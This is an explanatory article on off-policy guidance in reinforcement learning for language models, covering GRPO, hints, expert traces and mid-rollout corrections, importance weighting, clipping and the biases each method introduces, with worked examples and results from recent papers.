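# Off-policy guidance in reinforcement learning for language models

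## What is off-policy guidance, and when is it needed?

Off-policy guidance is a family of methods for training language models with reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote without help. With off-policy guidance, some of the training answers come partly from outside help, which may be a stronger model's solution, a hint, a correction inserted partway through, or an altered prompt. This help is not available when people use the model. Researchers use off-policy guidance mainly for problems so hard that the model almost never answers them correctly without help, and most of their experiments are in mathematics.

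The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The product of the token probabilities is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ writes the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. A rollout is one complete response, or one complete sequence of actions if the model is using a tool such as a search engine. Each rollout earns a reward. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple reward, in which a program extracts the final answer and gives 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so it rewards a lucky guess but gives nothing to a good argument with a slip in the last line.

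### From rewards to updates

Most of the methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The trainer samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

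$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

and every token in the rollout receives the same value. Suppose two rollouts out of eight are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct rollouts more probable and the wrong ones less so. An advantage here is purely a comparison with the other answers to the same prompt, which is why, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO. Yan and colleagues, among others, skip the division and keep the plain difference, +0.75 and −0.25 in this example.

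The policy then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The two sums average over the rollouts in the group and the tokens in each rollout. The importance ratio $r_{i,t}$ compares two probabilities for token $t$ of rollout $i$, both given the prompt and the tokens before it. It is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the snapshot of the policy that generated the group. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as the trainer takes several gradient steps on the same batch.

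Clipping limits how much that drift can increase the objective. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a rewarded rollout stops contributing to the gradient once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was at sampling, and a token in a penalised rollout does so at 0.8 times. The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms so that the gradient can still correct moves in the wrong direction. If a token in a rewarded rollout has become less likely, the unclipped term applies and the gradient raises the token's probability.

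The last term penalises the policy's KL divergence from a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* gave this term a weight of 0.04, sampled 64 rollouts per question, and took its rewards from a learned reward model. Yan and colleagues kept the group comparison, replaced the reward model with the automatic checker, and set the KL weight to zero.

### When every rollout fails

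If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then 0, and the policy-gradient part of the update vanishes whatever the importance ratios are. A group in which everything succeeds is just as uninformative. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, write the chance of getting a mixed group, for a prompt the policy solves with probability $p$, as

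$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

The ideal prompt is one the policy solves half the time. With a success rate of $p = 1\%$ and a group size of $G = 8$, all eight rollouts fail about 92% of the time ($0.99^8 \approx 0.923$), so fewer than 8% of groups contain anything to learn from. At $p = 0.1\%$, all eight fail about 99% of the time. Larger groups help, but slowly. At $p = 1\%$, a group of 64 rollouts requires eight times as much sampling, and all 64 still fail about 53% of the time.

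Hard prompts can still provide some training signal. Liao and colleagues call the problem a finite-sample one, meaning that the true gradient can be nonzero even when the estimate from eight rollouts is zero. A prompt with a 1% success rate yields a mixed group about once in 13 visits, and the lone correct rollout then gets a large advantage. But a prompt with a success rate of one in 100,000 needs roughly 12,500 visits to yield one mixed group, and few training runs could include that many.

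The number of prompts in this state depends heavily on the model. Liao and colleagues found that GRPO never drew a correct rollout for 40.2% of training prompts with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 10.3% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.3% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, all on the same prompt set. Guidance could unlock hardly any more prompts for the last model. But the difficulty returns on harder problems. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct produced a correct rollout on fewer than half of the problems in DAPO-MATH-17K, a widely used training set, even with 32 attempts at each. They also warn that a tight limit on answer length makes problems look harder than they are, because it cuts off long attempts before they finish. They therefore count a problem as hard only if the model fails all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each.

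Guidance is worth adding only when simpler remedies fail. The most common is to skip the dead groups and sample other prompts, which saves computation but tilts training towards problems the policy can already solve. Qu and colleagues tried several alternatives on their hard set. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy eventually learned to solve about 6% of the problems. Rewarding randomness in the policy's choices or loosening the upper clipping limit did no better, and both made the output's randomness grow uncontrollably. Mixing in easier problems sped up early progress but led to a lower plateau. Rewarding the policy when at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds made things worse as $k$ grew. These results come from one small model and a team proposing its own method, but the last one nearly follows from the definition of the reward, which gives the policy nothing when all $k$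 attempts fail.

In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At every size, most of the improvement came on problems the model could already solve within 16 attempts before training. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable on problems they already solve occasionally, and helps little with problems they never solve.

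Still, every model also learned some problems from outside its initial reach. This is in tension with *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the limit as structural and holds that more sampling cannot overcome it. That claim is hard to defend literally, because a language model gives nearly every token some probability. With a finite sampling budget, though, succeeding once in ten million attempts is little different in practice from never succeeding.

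### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy when they come from the policy being trained and off-policy when they come from some other distribution. The distribution that generated a sample is called the behaviour policy. The importance ratio is the sample's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that this ratio is always 1 when the data are strictly on-policy. Ordinary GRPO is already slightly off-policy after its first gradient step on a batch, and clipping is meant to limit the effect. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example answers, is much further off-policy when another model wrote the examples.

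Text that a policy generates itself can still be off-policy, because changing the prompt changes the distribution the network samples from. Suppose the policy writes a rollout $y$ after seeing both the prompt $x$ and a hint $h$, so that $y$ is sampled from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, h)$. The data are on-policy if the training step adjusts $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, h)$, and off-policy if it adjusts $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of the same words without the hint. In the on-policy case, the ratio of the probability being trained to the probability under which the text was sampled starts at 1. In the off-policy case, a sentence with probability 0.5 with the hint and 0.005 without it has a ratio of 0.01.

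Liao and colleagues tested this directly with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 4,500 very hard prompts. They sampled with hints in both runs and changed only the prompt used in the loss. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 59.2 with the hint kept in the loss and 56.5 with it dropped. This is a clean comparison, but only a single one on one model. Keeping the hint also has a drawback, because training then improves the policy with the hint, while users run the policy without it. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a hint can restore the learning signal without improving the policy that has to work without it.

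### Four forms of guidance

An ordinary sample is a rollout that the current policy produced from the plain prompt without help. A guided sample is any training sample shaped by help that will be absent later. Some guided samples are redirected samples, in which the policy wrote most of the text but a correction or an altered prompt changed what it went on to write.

A small problem shows how the forms differ. How many zeros are at the end of 100!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100? Each zero requires a factor of 2 and a factor of 5, and there are more 2s than 5s, so the answer is the number of 5s. There are 20 multiples of 5, and four of them (25, 50, 75 and 100) contain a second 5, which makes 24. A weak policy might leave out the second 5s and answer 20 in 99 of 100 rollouts. Current models solve this problem easily, but it stands in for a harder one. In a typical group of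 eight rollouts, all eight would answer 20 and receive a reward of 0, so the policy would get no update.

With **a full expert trace**, the trainer takes a complete worked solution from a stronger model, like the one just given, and adds it to a group with seven of the policy's own rollouts. The baseline becomes 1/8, the expert trace gets an advantage of +7/8 and each failure gets −1/8, so the group produces an update again. LUFFY (Yan et al.) does this with solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Because the policy wrote none of the rewarded text, the update pushes it towards all of that text, including phrasing that has nothing to do with counting fives.

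A **hint** for this problem might be "some multiples of 5 contain more than one 5", after which the policy writes the whole solution. A **prefix** is the opening of a solution, such as "Each zero takes a 2 and a 5. Twos are plentiful, so count fives, and note that 25 has two", which the policy then continues. If some of the eight attempts now reach the correct answer, 24, and others do not, the group is mixed.

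In this form, the help stays in the prompt during training, and the policy gets no reward for reproducing it. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) make that explicit in *Reuse your FLOPs* by masking the gradient on the prefix. Qu and colleagues describe the result as on-policy actions from off-policy states, meaning that the policy generates every step after a starting point that came from another source.

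Too much help removes the training signal, just as too little does. If the prompt includes "the answer is 24", the policy will succeed on all eight attempts, and the advantages will again be zero. Qu and colleagues try evenly spaced prefixes and keep the shortest one that lets the untrained model succeed at least once. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) makes one pass through the data without hints, then reveals the first slice of the reference solution for problems on which every rollout failed. The policy can also produce its own hint without a stronger model, as in Liao and colleagues' method, where it condenses a reference solution into a short plan.

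**A correction can be inserted into the rollout.** Suppose the policy, starting without help, writes "There are 20 multiples of 5 up to 100. So 100! ends in 20 zeros." A judge model reads this, deletes the second sentence and writes "But 25, 50, 75 and 100 each contain two 5s." The policy then continues and may add 4 to get the correct total of 24. *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) runs this loop for mathematics in chunks of 512 tokens, with at most four reviews per rollout and at most 64 tokens per correction, so the judge writes at most 256 tokens of an answer. The policy writes the rest, but the tokens after a correction continue a text that the policy would seldom have reached on its own.

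**A prompt changed between sampling and training.** The policy sees the hint about repeated fives, writes a full solution, and reaches 24. The trainer then removes the hint from the record and trains on the plain question paired with that solution. Nath and colleagues do this in their method, Guide. They sample $k$ plain rollouts, add $k$ hinted ones only if all the plain ones fail, and use the ratio

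$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})}$$

with the hint in the denominator alone. Training now acts on the policy that people will actually use, which keeping the hint in the prompt does not do directly. The price is that a solution entirely in the policy's own words has become off-policy data. Ji and colleagues take the same route for agents that search the web, where the help is a list of actions from a successful attempt.

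### Older relatives

Robotics researchers faced the same problem more than a decade ago. Levine and Koltun (2013), in *Variational Policy Search via Trajectory Optimization*, observed that a method which improves a policy by trial must first discover successful trials, and that random exploration seldom does so in complex tasks. Guided policy search found them with trajectory optimisation, which computes a good sequence of movements. *Exploring Deep and Recurrent Architectures for Optimal Control* (2013) describes a version that closely resembles current methods. It builds a distribution of good trajectories, starts the policy with supervised learning on samples from it, then alternates between improving the policy with importance-weighted data and drawing fresh on-policy samples. The idea of starting with imitation came from learning from demonstrations, and survives in the practice of running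 SFT before reinforcement learning. Later variants discouraged the guide and policy from diverging. *Data Generation as Sequential Decision Making* (2015) describes a penalty on the distance between their trajectories, and *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) describes constraints that aim to make the two agree by the end of training.

A second line of work comes from imitation learning. A learner's actions determine what it sees next, so a learner trained only on situations an expert reached does badly in the ones its own mistakes create. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses this with DAgger, an algorithm that lets the learner act, collects the expert's choice of action in the situations the learner reached, and adds those to the training data. Ross and colleagues describe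 the aim as good performance under the distribution that the policy itself induces. Correcting a rollout in the middle is similar, except that Chen and colleagues train on the final reward and do not treat the correction as a label to copy.

Some parts of off-policy guidance are much easier with language models. The state is only text, so a trainer can restart from any point in a solution by pasting the text up to that point into the prompt, whereas a robot needs a simulator or someone to reposition its arm. Guidance can also be written in plain language, which a model that follows instructions can use immediately, so the guide can be the same network with a longer prompt. But importance weighting is harder. A stronger model may divide text into different tokens, and existing datasets of its solutions often lack the probabilities needed to compute the importance ratio. Yan and colleagues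 set the ratio's denominator to 1 partly for these reasons. Answers also run to thousands of tokens, and modest per-token ratios become extreme when multiplied over that length.

### The price of help

Off-policy guidance lets training reach answers the policy would not have found on its own, but it also makes the training data less like what the policy would write. These two effects are hard to separate, because a policy that readily wrote such answers would not have needed the guidance.

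The drawback is clearest in full imitation. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell for the first few passes through the data, then rose above the starting level, and then slipped a little as the model overfitted. Chen and colleagues give a bound for the milder case of sparse corrections. If the policy gives every correct next token a probability of at least $\nu$, then correcting $N$ tokens can produce rollouts up to $(1/\nu)^N$ times rarer than sampling alone would. With $\nu = 1\%$, this factor is a hundred for one corrected token and a million for three. They also assume a floor, a likelihood below which the policy can no longer learn reliably from a rollout even if it is correct, but they do not derive its value.

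Ji and colleagues measured the drift by adding up, for each rollout, the logarithms of the ratios between plain-prompt and guided-prompt token probabilities. The variance of this sum kept growing as they revealed more reference actions. High variance means that a few rollouts can dominate an importance-weighted update. They therefore offer no help until every rollout in an unaided group has failed, and then search for the shortest list of actions that brings back a reward.

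## Why does a sample from another source bias the update?

Reinforcement learning estimates a gradient from samples, and the estimate is right on average only if each answer appears as often as the policy would write it. Guidance from another source changes how often answers appear, and so biases the estimate. A trainer can compensate by weighting each sample with an importance ratio, but over a long answer the exact weights vary too much to use, and the usual approximations leave some of the bias.

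### The gradient with borrowed samples

For a prompt $x$, the policy's expected reward is a sum over every possible answer, $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)$. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The trainer samples answers from the policy and averages $R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over them. It doesn't need to multiply each term by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, because likely answers already appear more often in the sample.

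Now let the samples come from a behaviour policy $\mu$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\mu(y)$ gives

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

and the ratio restores the frequencies that the policy would have produced. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, prove this for the case where $\mu$ is the same network with guidance in its prompt. Their proof needs one condition: every correct answer that the plain policy could write must also have some chance of appearing under guidance.

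A trainer that treats the samples as ordinary leaves the ratio out and computes

$$\tilde g=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

With a 0/1 reward, this is exactly the gradient of SFT on the helper's correct answers. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) show in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* that such an update converges to a policy proportional to $\mu(y)R(y)$, which here is the helper's own distribution over correct answers. The true objective gives every correct answer the same reward, so a policy that always solved the problem in different wording would score just as well. The bias towards the helper's wording therefore comes entirely from the sampling.

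Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update when the policy samples its own answers, because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over them. It doesn't average to zero over the helper's answers, so without the importance ratio, subtracting the baseline adds a further bias, whichever rollouts the trainer averages to compute the baseline.

Suppose that at some point in a solution the policy gives a token probability 0.02 and the helper gives it 0.8. In a thousand visits to that point, the policy would write the token 20 times and the helper 800 times. The correct weight is 0.02/0.8 = 0.025, which makes the helper's 800 appearances count as 20. If the trainer treats the token as if the policy had written it, it divides the policy's probability by the policy's own earlier probability, which gives a weight of 1, 40 times too large. Together, the other tokens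 have probability 0.98 under the policy and 0.2 under the helper, so they should get a weight of 4.9, but they also get 1, which is too small.

### The correction in REX-RAG

In *REX-RAG*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) do this calculation for models that answer questions using a search engine. When a rollout ends in a wrong answer, their trainer sometimes goes back to just before that answer, inserts a phrase that suggests another line of reasoning, and lets the policy continue. The phrase comes from a pool of 30 that GPT-4.5 wrote. Each training group mixes a few of these redirected samples with ordinary rollouts.

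Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the mixture. The error from treating everything as ordinary is the difference between two token ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}-\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}\right)$$

The error is positive wherever a token is more likely in the mixture than under the old policy, as in the inserted phrases, and negative wherever it is less likely. With the helper alone as $\mu$, the example token has an error of 1 − 0.025 = 0.975. Jiang and colleagues expect harm whether the rollout fails or succeeds. If it fails, the overweighted tokens lose probability so quickly that the policy may stop producing them. If it succeeds, they take probability from the alternatives, and the policy's outputs lose their variety (entropy collapse). Clipping can't prevent this on the first gradient step, when the uncorrected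 ratio is exactly 1.

Their correction has two parts. The trainer first discards the redirected rollouts that are least likely under the current policy, so that redirected rollouts number at most about 12% of the ordinary ones. It then weights each remaining token by

$$\omega=\frac{(1+\alpha)\,\pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta+\alpha\,\pi_\varepsilon}$$

where $\alpha=0.12$ and $\pi_\varepsilon$ is a model of the redirected rollouts, in which the probabilities of inserted words come from counting how often they follow one another in the phrase pool. The formula, known as the balance heuristic, comes from computer graphics. It treats every sample as a draw from the pooled mixture, whichever source produced it. If the helper in the earlier example supplied the redirected share, the token would get a weight of 0.0224/0.116, or about 0.19. That is larger than 0.025 because the ordinary rollouts in the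 pool contain the token less often than the helper's do. No token can get a weight above 1.12, which removes the danger of a few samples dominating the update.

With Qwen2.5-3B, the method answered 38.7% of questions correctly on average across seven benchmarks, against 33.6% for the best competitor. With the 7B model the figures were 43.2% and 39.6%. The comparison is somewhat generous to REX-RAG, since it allowed five searches per rollout where the competitor, Search-R1, allowed two, and most of the competitors' scores came from earlier papers. The ablation on the 3B model is more informative:

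| Version | Average of seven | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 38.7 | 60.4 | 39.7 |
| No importance weights | 33.4 | 61.8 | 28.8 |
| No filtering | 28.2 | 54.2 | 26.4 |
| Neither | 29.1 | 56.1 | 26.0 |

Adding redirected rollouts with no safeguards gave an average score of 29.1, below the 31.2 that Search-R1 reached from the base model without them. The importance weights raised the average by 5.3 points on filtered rollouts but lowered it slightly on unfiltered ones. Almost all of the gain came from questions that require several searches, such as those in 2WikiMultiHopQA. On simple factual questions like TriviaQA's, the version without weights did about as well or slightly better. Jiang and colleagues tested significance across questions, which doesn't show how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

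They also call the gradient with $\mu$ in the denominator unbiased. It would be if the ratio covered the whole answer, but they compute a separate ratio for each token.

### Why exact correction is impractical

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios. An answer of twenty tokens, each with a ratio of 0.5, gets a weight of $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million, so it contributes almost nothing to the update. The weights must still average 1 in expectation over the helper's samples. If typical answers get almost no weight, a few rare ones must get very large weights, and a training run may never draw them.

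Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give a formula for the variance. If the token ratios are independent, then for an answer of $H$ tokens

$$\text{Var}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\big(1+\chi_t^2\big)-1$$

where $\chi_t^2$ is the variance of the ratio at token $t$. In the example, the ratio is 0.025 with probability 0.8 and 4.9 with probability 0.2, so its variance is about 3.8. Five such tokens in an otherwise identical answer give a variance of about 2,550. Small differences also add up. With a variance of just 0.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the total is about 21,000. By a standard rule of thumb, it would then take some 21,000 weighted rollouts to match the information in one ordinary rollout.

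One way to stabilize the weight is to take the $H$-th root of the product, as the algorithm Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) does. Twenty ratios of 0.5 then give a weight of 0.5. But as Zhang, Ye and colleagues point out, this is no longer the correct weight. In this example it is about half a million times too large.

### Token ratios and the text before them

GRPO and most of its relatives multiply each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) separates the full correction at token $t$ into two factors:

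$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\mu(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}=\underbrace{\frac{\text{chance that }\pi_\theta\text{ writes }y_{<t}}{\text{chance that }\mu\text{ writes }y_{<t}}}_{\text{preceding text}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{next token}}$$

Token-level correction keeps only the second factor. It corrects the choice of each token given the preceding text, but that text still appears as often as the helper would write it.

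This matters most for redirected samples. After a correction or a prefix, the policy writes the rest of the solution from its own distribution, so the ratio for each of those tokens is 1, even if the policy would have reached the correction on its own only once in a million rollouts. Weighting each token by its ratio therefore changes nothing for most of the answer. For this reason, *MOER* (2026), which trains on completions of expert prefixes, treats the completions as off-policy.

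The greater danger in training on another source's samples is that the update credits earlier steps by how well that source finishes from them, rather than how well the policy would. According to *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), the token-weighted gradient evaluates the policy's choices using both histories and continuations from the behaviour policy. Suppose a helper succeeds with induction 90% of the time and with direct calculation 50% of the time, while the policy succeeds 5% and 20% of the time, respectively. Training on the helper's rollouts with token ratios will make the policy start more induction proofs because the helper finishes them well, even though the policy would do better to calculate. Training on text the policy seldom reaches isn't necessarily harmful in itself, since someone who never thinks of induction can still usefully practise finishing induction proofs.

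*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) raises a related objection. If two answers share an opening and then diverge, the opening tokens get the same ratios in both, even if the policy is far more likely to produce one answer than the other. A ratio for the whole sequence can differ between them, but it needs clipping to control its variance.

As a compromise, Zhang, Ye and colleagues propose multiplying the ratios up to the current token and ignoring the later ones, which average 1 and add only noise. With a variance of 0.01 per token, the weight at token 100 has a variance of 1.7, but by the last token of a long answer the variance is no lower than that of the full product. They prove that this weight is unbiased if the advantage depends only on the text so far. The proof doesn't apply to their working algorithm, because that algorithm clips the weights and uses the reward for the whole rollout,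 which depends on what the behaviour policy wrote later. The algorithm still scored higher on average than GRPO and GSPO on competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. The behaviour policy was an earlier snapshot of the model.

Agrawal and colleagues' analysis of guided prompts has a similar gap. They prove that the estimator is unbiased when it uses the ratio for the whole response. They also prove that its variance is at most $e^{2n\eta}-1$ when it uses the ratio for a single token, where $n$ is the number of guidance tokens and $\eta$ limits how far one of those tokens can shift the log-probability of the next word. This bound is attractive because it doesn't depend on the length of the answer. However, neither estimator has both properties, and their experiments use the token ratio.

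### Selection by success

Some trainers keep only the rollouts that reach the right answer. For the policy's own rollouts this is nearly harmless. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{correct}\big]=\frac{\nabla J}{p}$$

since $\nabla J$ is a sum over correct answers only, and conditioning on success divides each one's probability by $p$. At $p=1\%$ the average is a hundred times larger than the true gradient but points in exactly the same direction. Across many prompts, the effect is to give hard ones more influence.

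For guided rollouts that succeed with probability $q$, the same average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{correct}\big]=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\frac{\mu(y)}{q}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

which points towards the guided distribution over correct answers. Dividing by a success rate can't repair this, because the proportions among the correct answers have changed. Suppose the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, nine times in ten by algebra and otherwise by a geometric argument. A hint about geometry might raise the success rate to 50%, with every success geometric. The policy's own successes would mostly reinforce the algebra, while the guided ones reinforce only the geometry. A rollout that just repeats what the hint gave away also passes the filter, as long as the final answer is right.

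Agrawal and colleagues calculate the average weight guided rollouts should get if the trainer corrects them exactly. If the policy's success rate is $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it, successes should get $p/q$ and failures $(1-p)/(1-q)$. With $p=1\%$ and $q=50\%$, the weights are 0.02 and 1.98. The researchers see this as a sensible way to assign credit, because a success counts only to the extent that the policy could have produced it without the hint, and a failure despite the hint counts almost double.

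Guidance makes success 50 times as common, but the correction makes each success count for a fiftieth as much, so the expected update does not change. Agrawal and colleagues reply that failures still produce an update when $p$ is close to zero, provided that the average gradient over the policy's failures is not zero. However, that average is nearly zero, because the gradients $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ average to zero over all the policy's answers, and almost all of those answers are failures when $p$ is close to zero. Because the estimator is unbiased, the success and failure terms in their formula add up to $\nabla J$, which is tiny on a prompt the policy can hardly ever solve.

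Exact correction can make the estimate steadier. If a hint mainly brings out solutions that the policy already writes once in a hundred attempts, the trainer gets many examples with small weights instead of one lucky success with a large weight. If the hint brings out solutions the policy would practically never write, this advantage disappears. A method that learns quickly from such prompts must be relying on the bias, so the aim is to choose a tolerable bias rather than to eliminate it.

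In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, a partial correction worked better than none. When they trained on guided rollouts as if these were ordinary, the gradients grew and the reward collapsed, but training was stable with token ratios. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 595 problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 31.7% with their method and 27.8% with ordinary GRPO, which had almost nothing to learn from. Their version of POPE, which keeps the guidance in the loss, reached 30.3%. That 1.4-point margin is not large, and Liao and colleagues found the opposite, with higher scores when the hint was kept in the loss than when it was dropped. The gains over GRPO were 1.7 points for the 3B model and 1.8 for the 1.5B model, with one training run each.

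### Clipping and missing answers

The effect of clipping on a guided token depends on which ratio the trainer clips. For example, a guided token might have probability 0.02 under the policy and 0.8 under the helper. If the trainer treats the token as if the policy had sampled it, the ratio starts at 1. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping stops the increase once the policy's probability reaches 0.024. This slows the drift but doesn't change its direction. If the probability rises by 20% at each rewarded visit, it reaches about 0.77 after 20 visits. Many trainers also take only one gradient step per batch, in which case the ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect.

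When the helper's probability is the denominator of the ratio, clipping affects successful and failed rollouts differently. Suppose a token has probability 0.02 under the policy and 0.8 under the helper, for a ratio of 0.025. In a successful rollout, the token has a weight of 0.025, and the upper limit doesn't apply until the policy's probability reaches 0.96. In a failed rollout, the ratio is already below the lower limit of 0.8, so clipping removes the token from the update and the policy doesn't learn to avoid it. Now suppose a token has probability 0.9 under the policy and 0.1 under the helper, for a ratio of 9. If the rollout succeeds, clipping removes the token. If it fails, the objective uses the unclipped term, and the penalty has nine times its normal weight. The largest updates from guided data can therefore be penalties on tokens the policy would normally use.

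Neither clipping nor weighting can correct for answers that are missing from the data. A weight multiplies a term in an average, and an answer that nobody sampled contributes no term. Hard prompts had this problem to begin with, and guidance solves it only for the answers that the helper happens to write. If a helper always uses induction, the trainer cannot learn from its rollouts that direct calculation also works, however they are weighted. A single stored expert trace is the extreme case, since the behaviour policy is then effectively one fixed text. The trace also contains none of the trained policy's typical mistakes, so the trainer cannot penalise them. Keeping ordinary rollouts in the group restores the trained policy's own answers, good and bad, to the data.

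### The case for ignoring the ratio

Some researchers think the worry about ratios is overdone. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive the core of GRPO without assuming anything about where the samples come from. (REINFORCE is the classic policy-gradient algorithm on which GRPO builds.) They start from the aim of increasing reward while staying near the current policy $\pi_k$, with a penalty of strength $\tau$ on the KL divergence. The best policy $\pi$ for that aim satisfies, for any two answers,

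$$R(y_1)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_k(y_1\mid x)}=R(y_2)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_k(y_2\mid x)}$$

The condition holds for every pair of answers, so a trainer can check it on any pair, whoever wrote them. Yao and colleagues turn it into a loss by squaring the difference between the two sides and summing over all pairs in a group of $G$ answers. One gradient step on that loss from $\pi_k$ is, up to a constant,

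$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(R_i-\bar R\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward. This is the GRPO update with no importance ratio.

The derivation shows that the uncorrected update is a step on a reasonable loss, but repeating that step may not lead to a good policy. Yao and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. The behaviour policy picks them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the mean reward is 0.58. The update pushes each action by its advantage (its reward minus the mean) times its frequency, which comes to −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The second action gets about three times the push of the best one, and the policy converges to it. A helper that favours a good but suboptimal method could have the same effect.

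Experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that clipping matters far more than importance weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small Qwen model learned equally well with and without importance weights as long as the trainer used clipping. Without clipping, training collapsed. Widening the clipping limits from 0.8 and 1.2 to 0.4 and 3 made learning faster in every setting except the one that used only data from the initial model. The trainer still needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, because the clipping rule compares the policy with the behaviour policy. All of the data came from earlier versions of the same model, and Yao and colleagues leave expert data to future work.

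Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, keep the ratio for the whole response and ask when an off-policy update improves the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_k)\ \ge\ L_\mu(\pi)-2\,\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}\,\text{TV}(\pi,\mu)-2\,\text{TV}(\pi_k,\mu)$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $L_\mu(\pi)$ is its expected advantage measured against the behaviour policy's rewards, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. TV is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Mroueh and colleagues conclude that off-policy GRPO improves the reward if the behaviour policy stays close to the current one and the behaviour policy's rewards vary.

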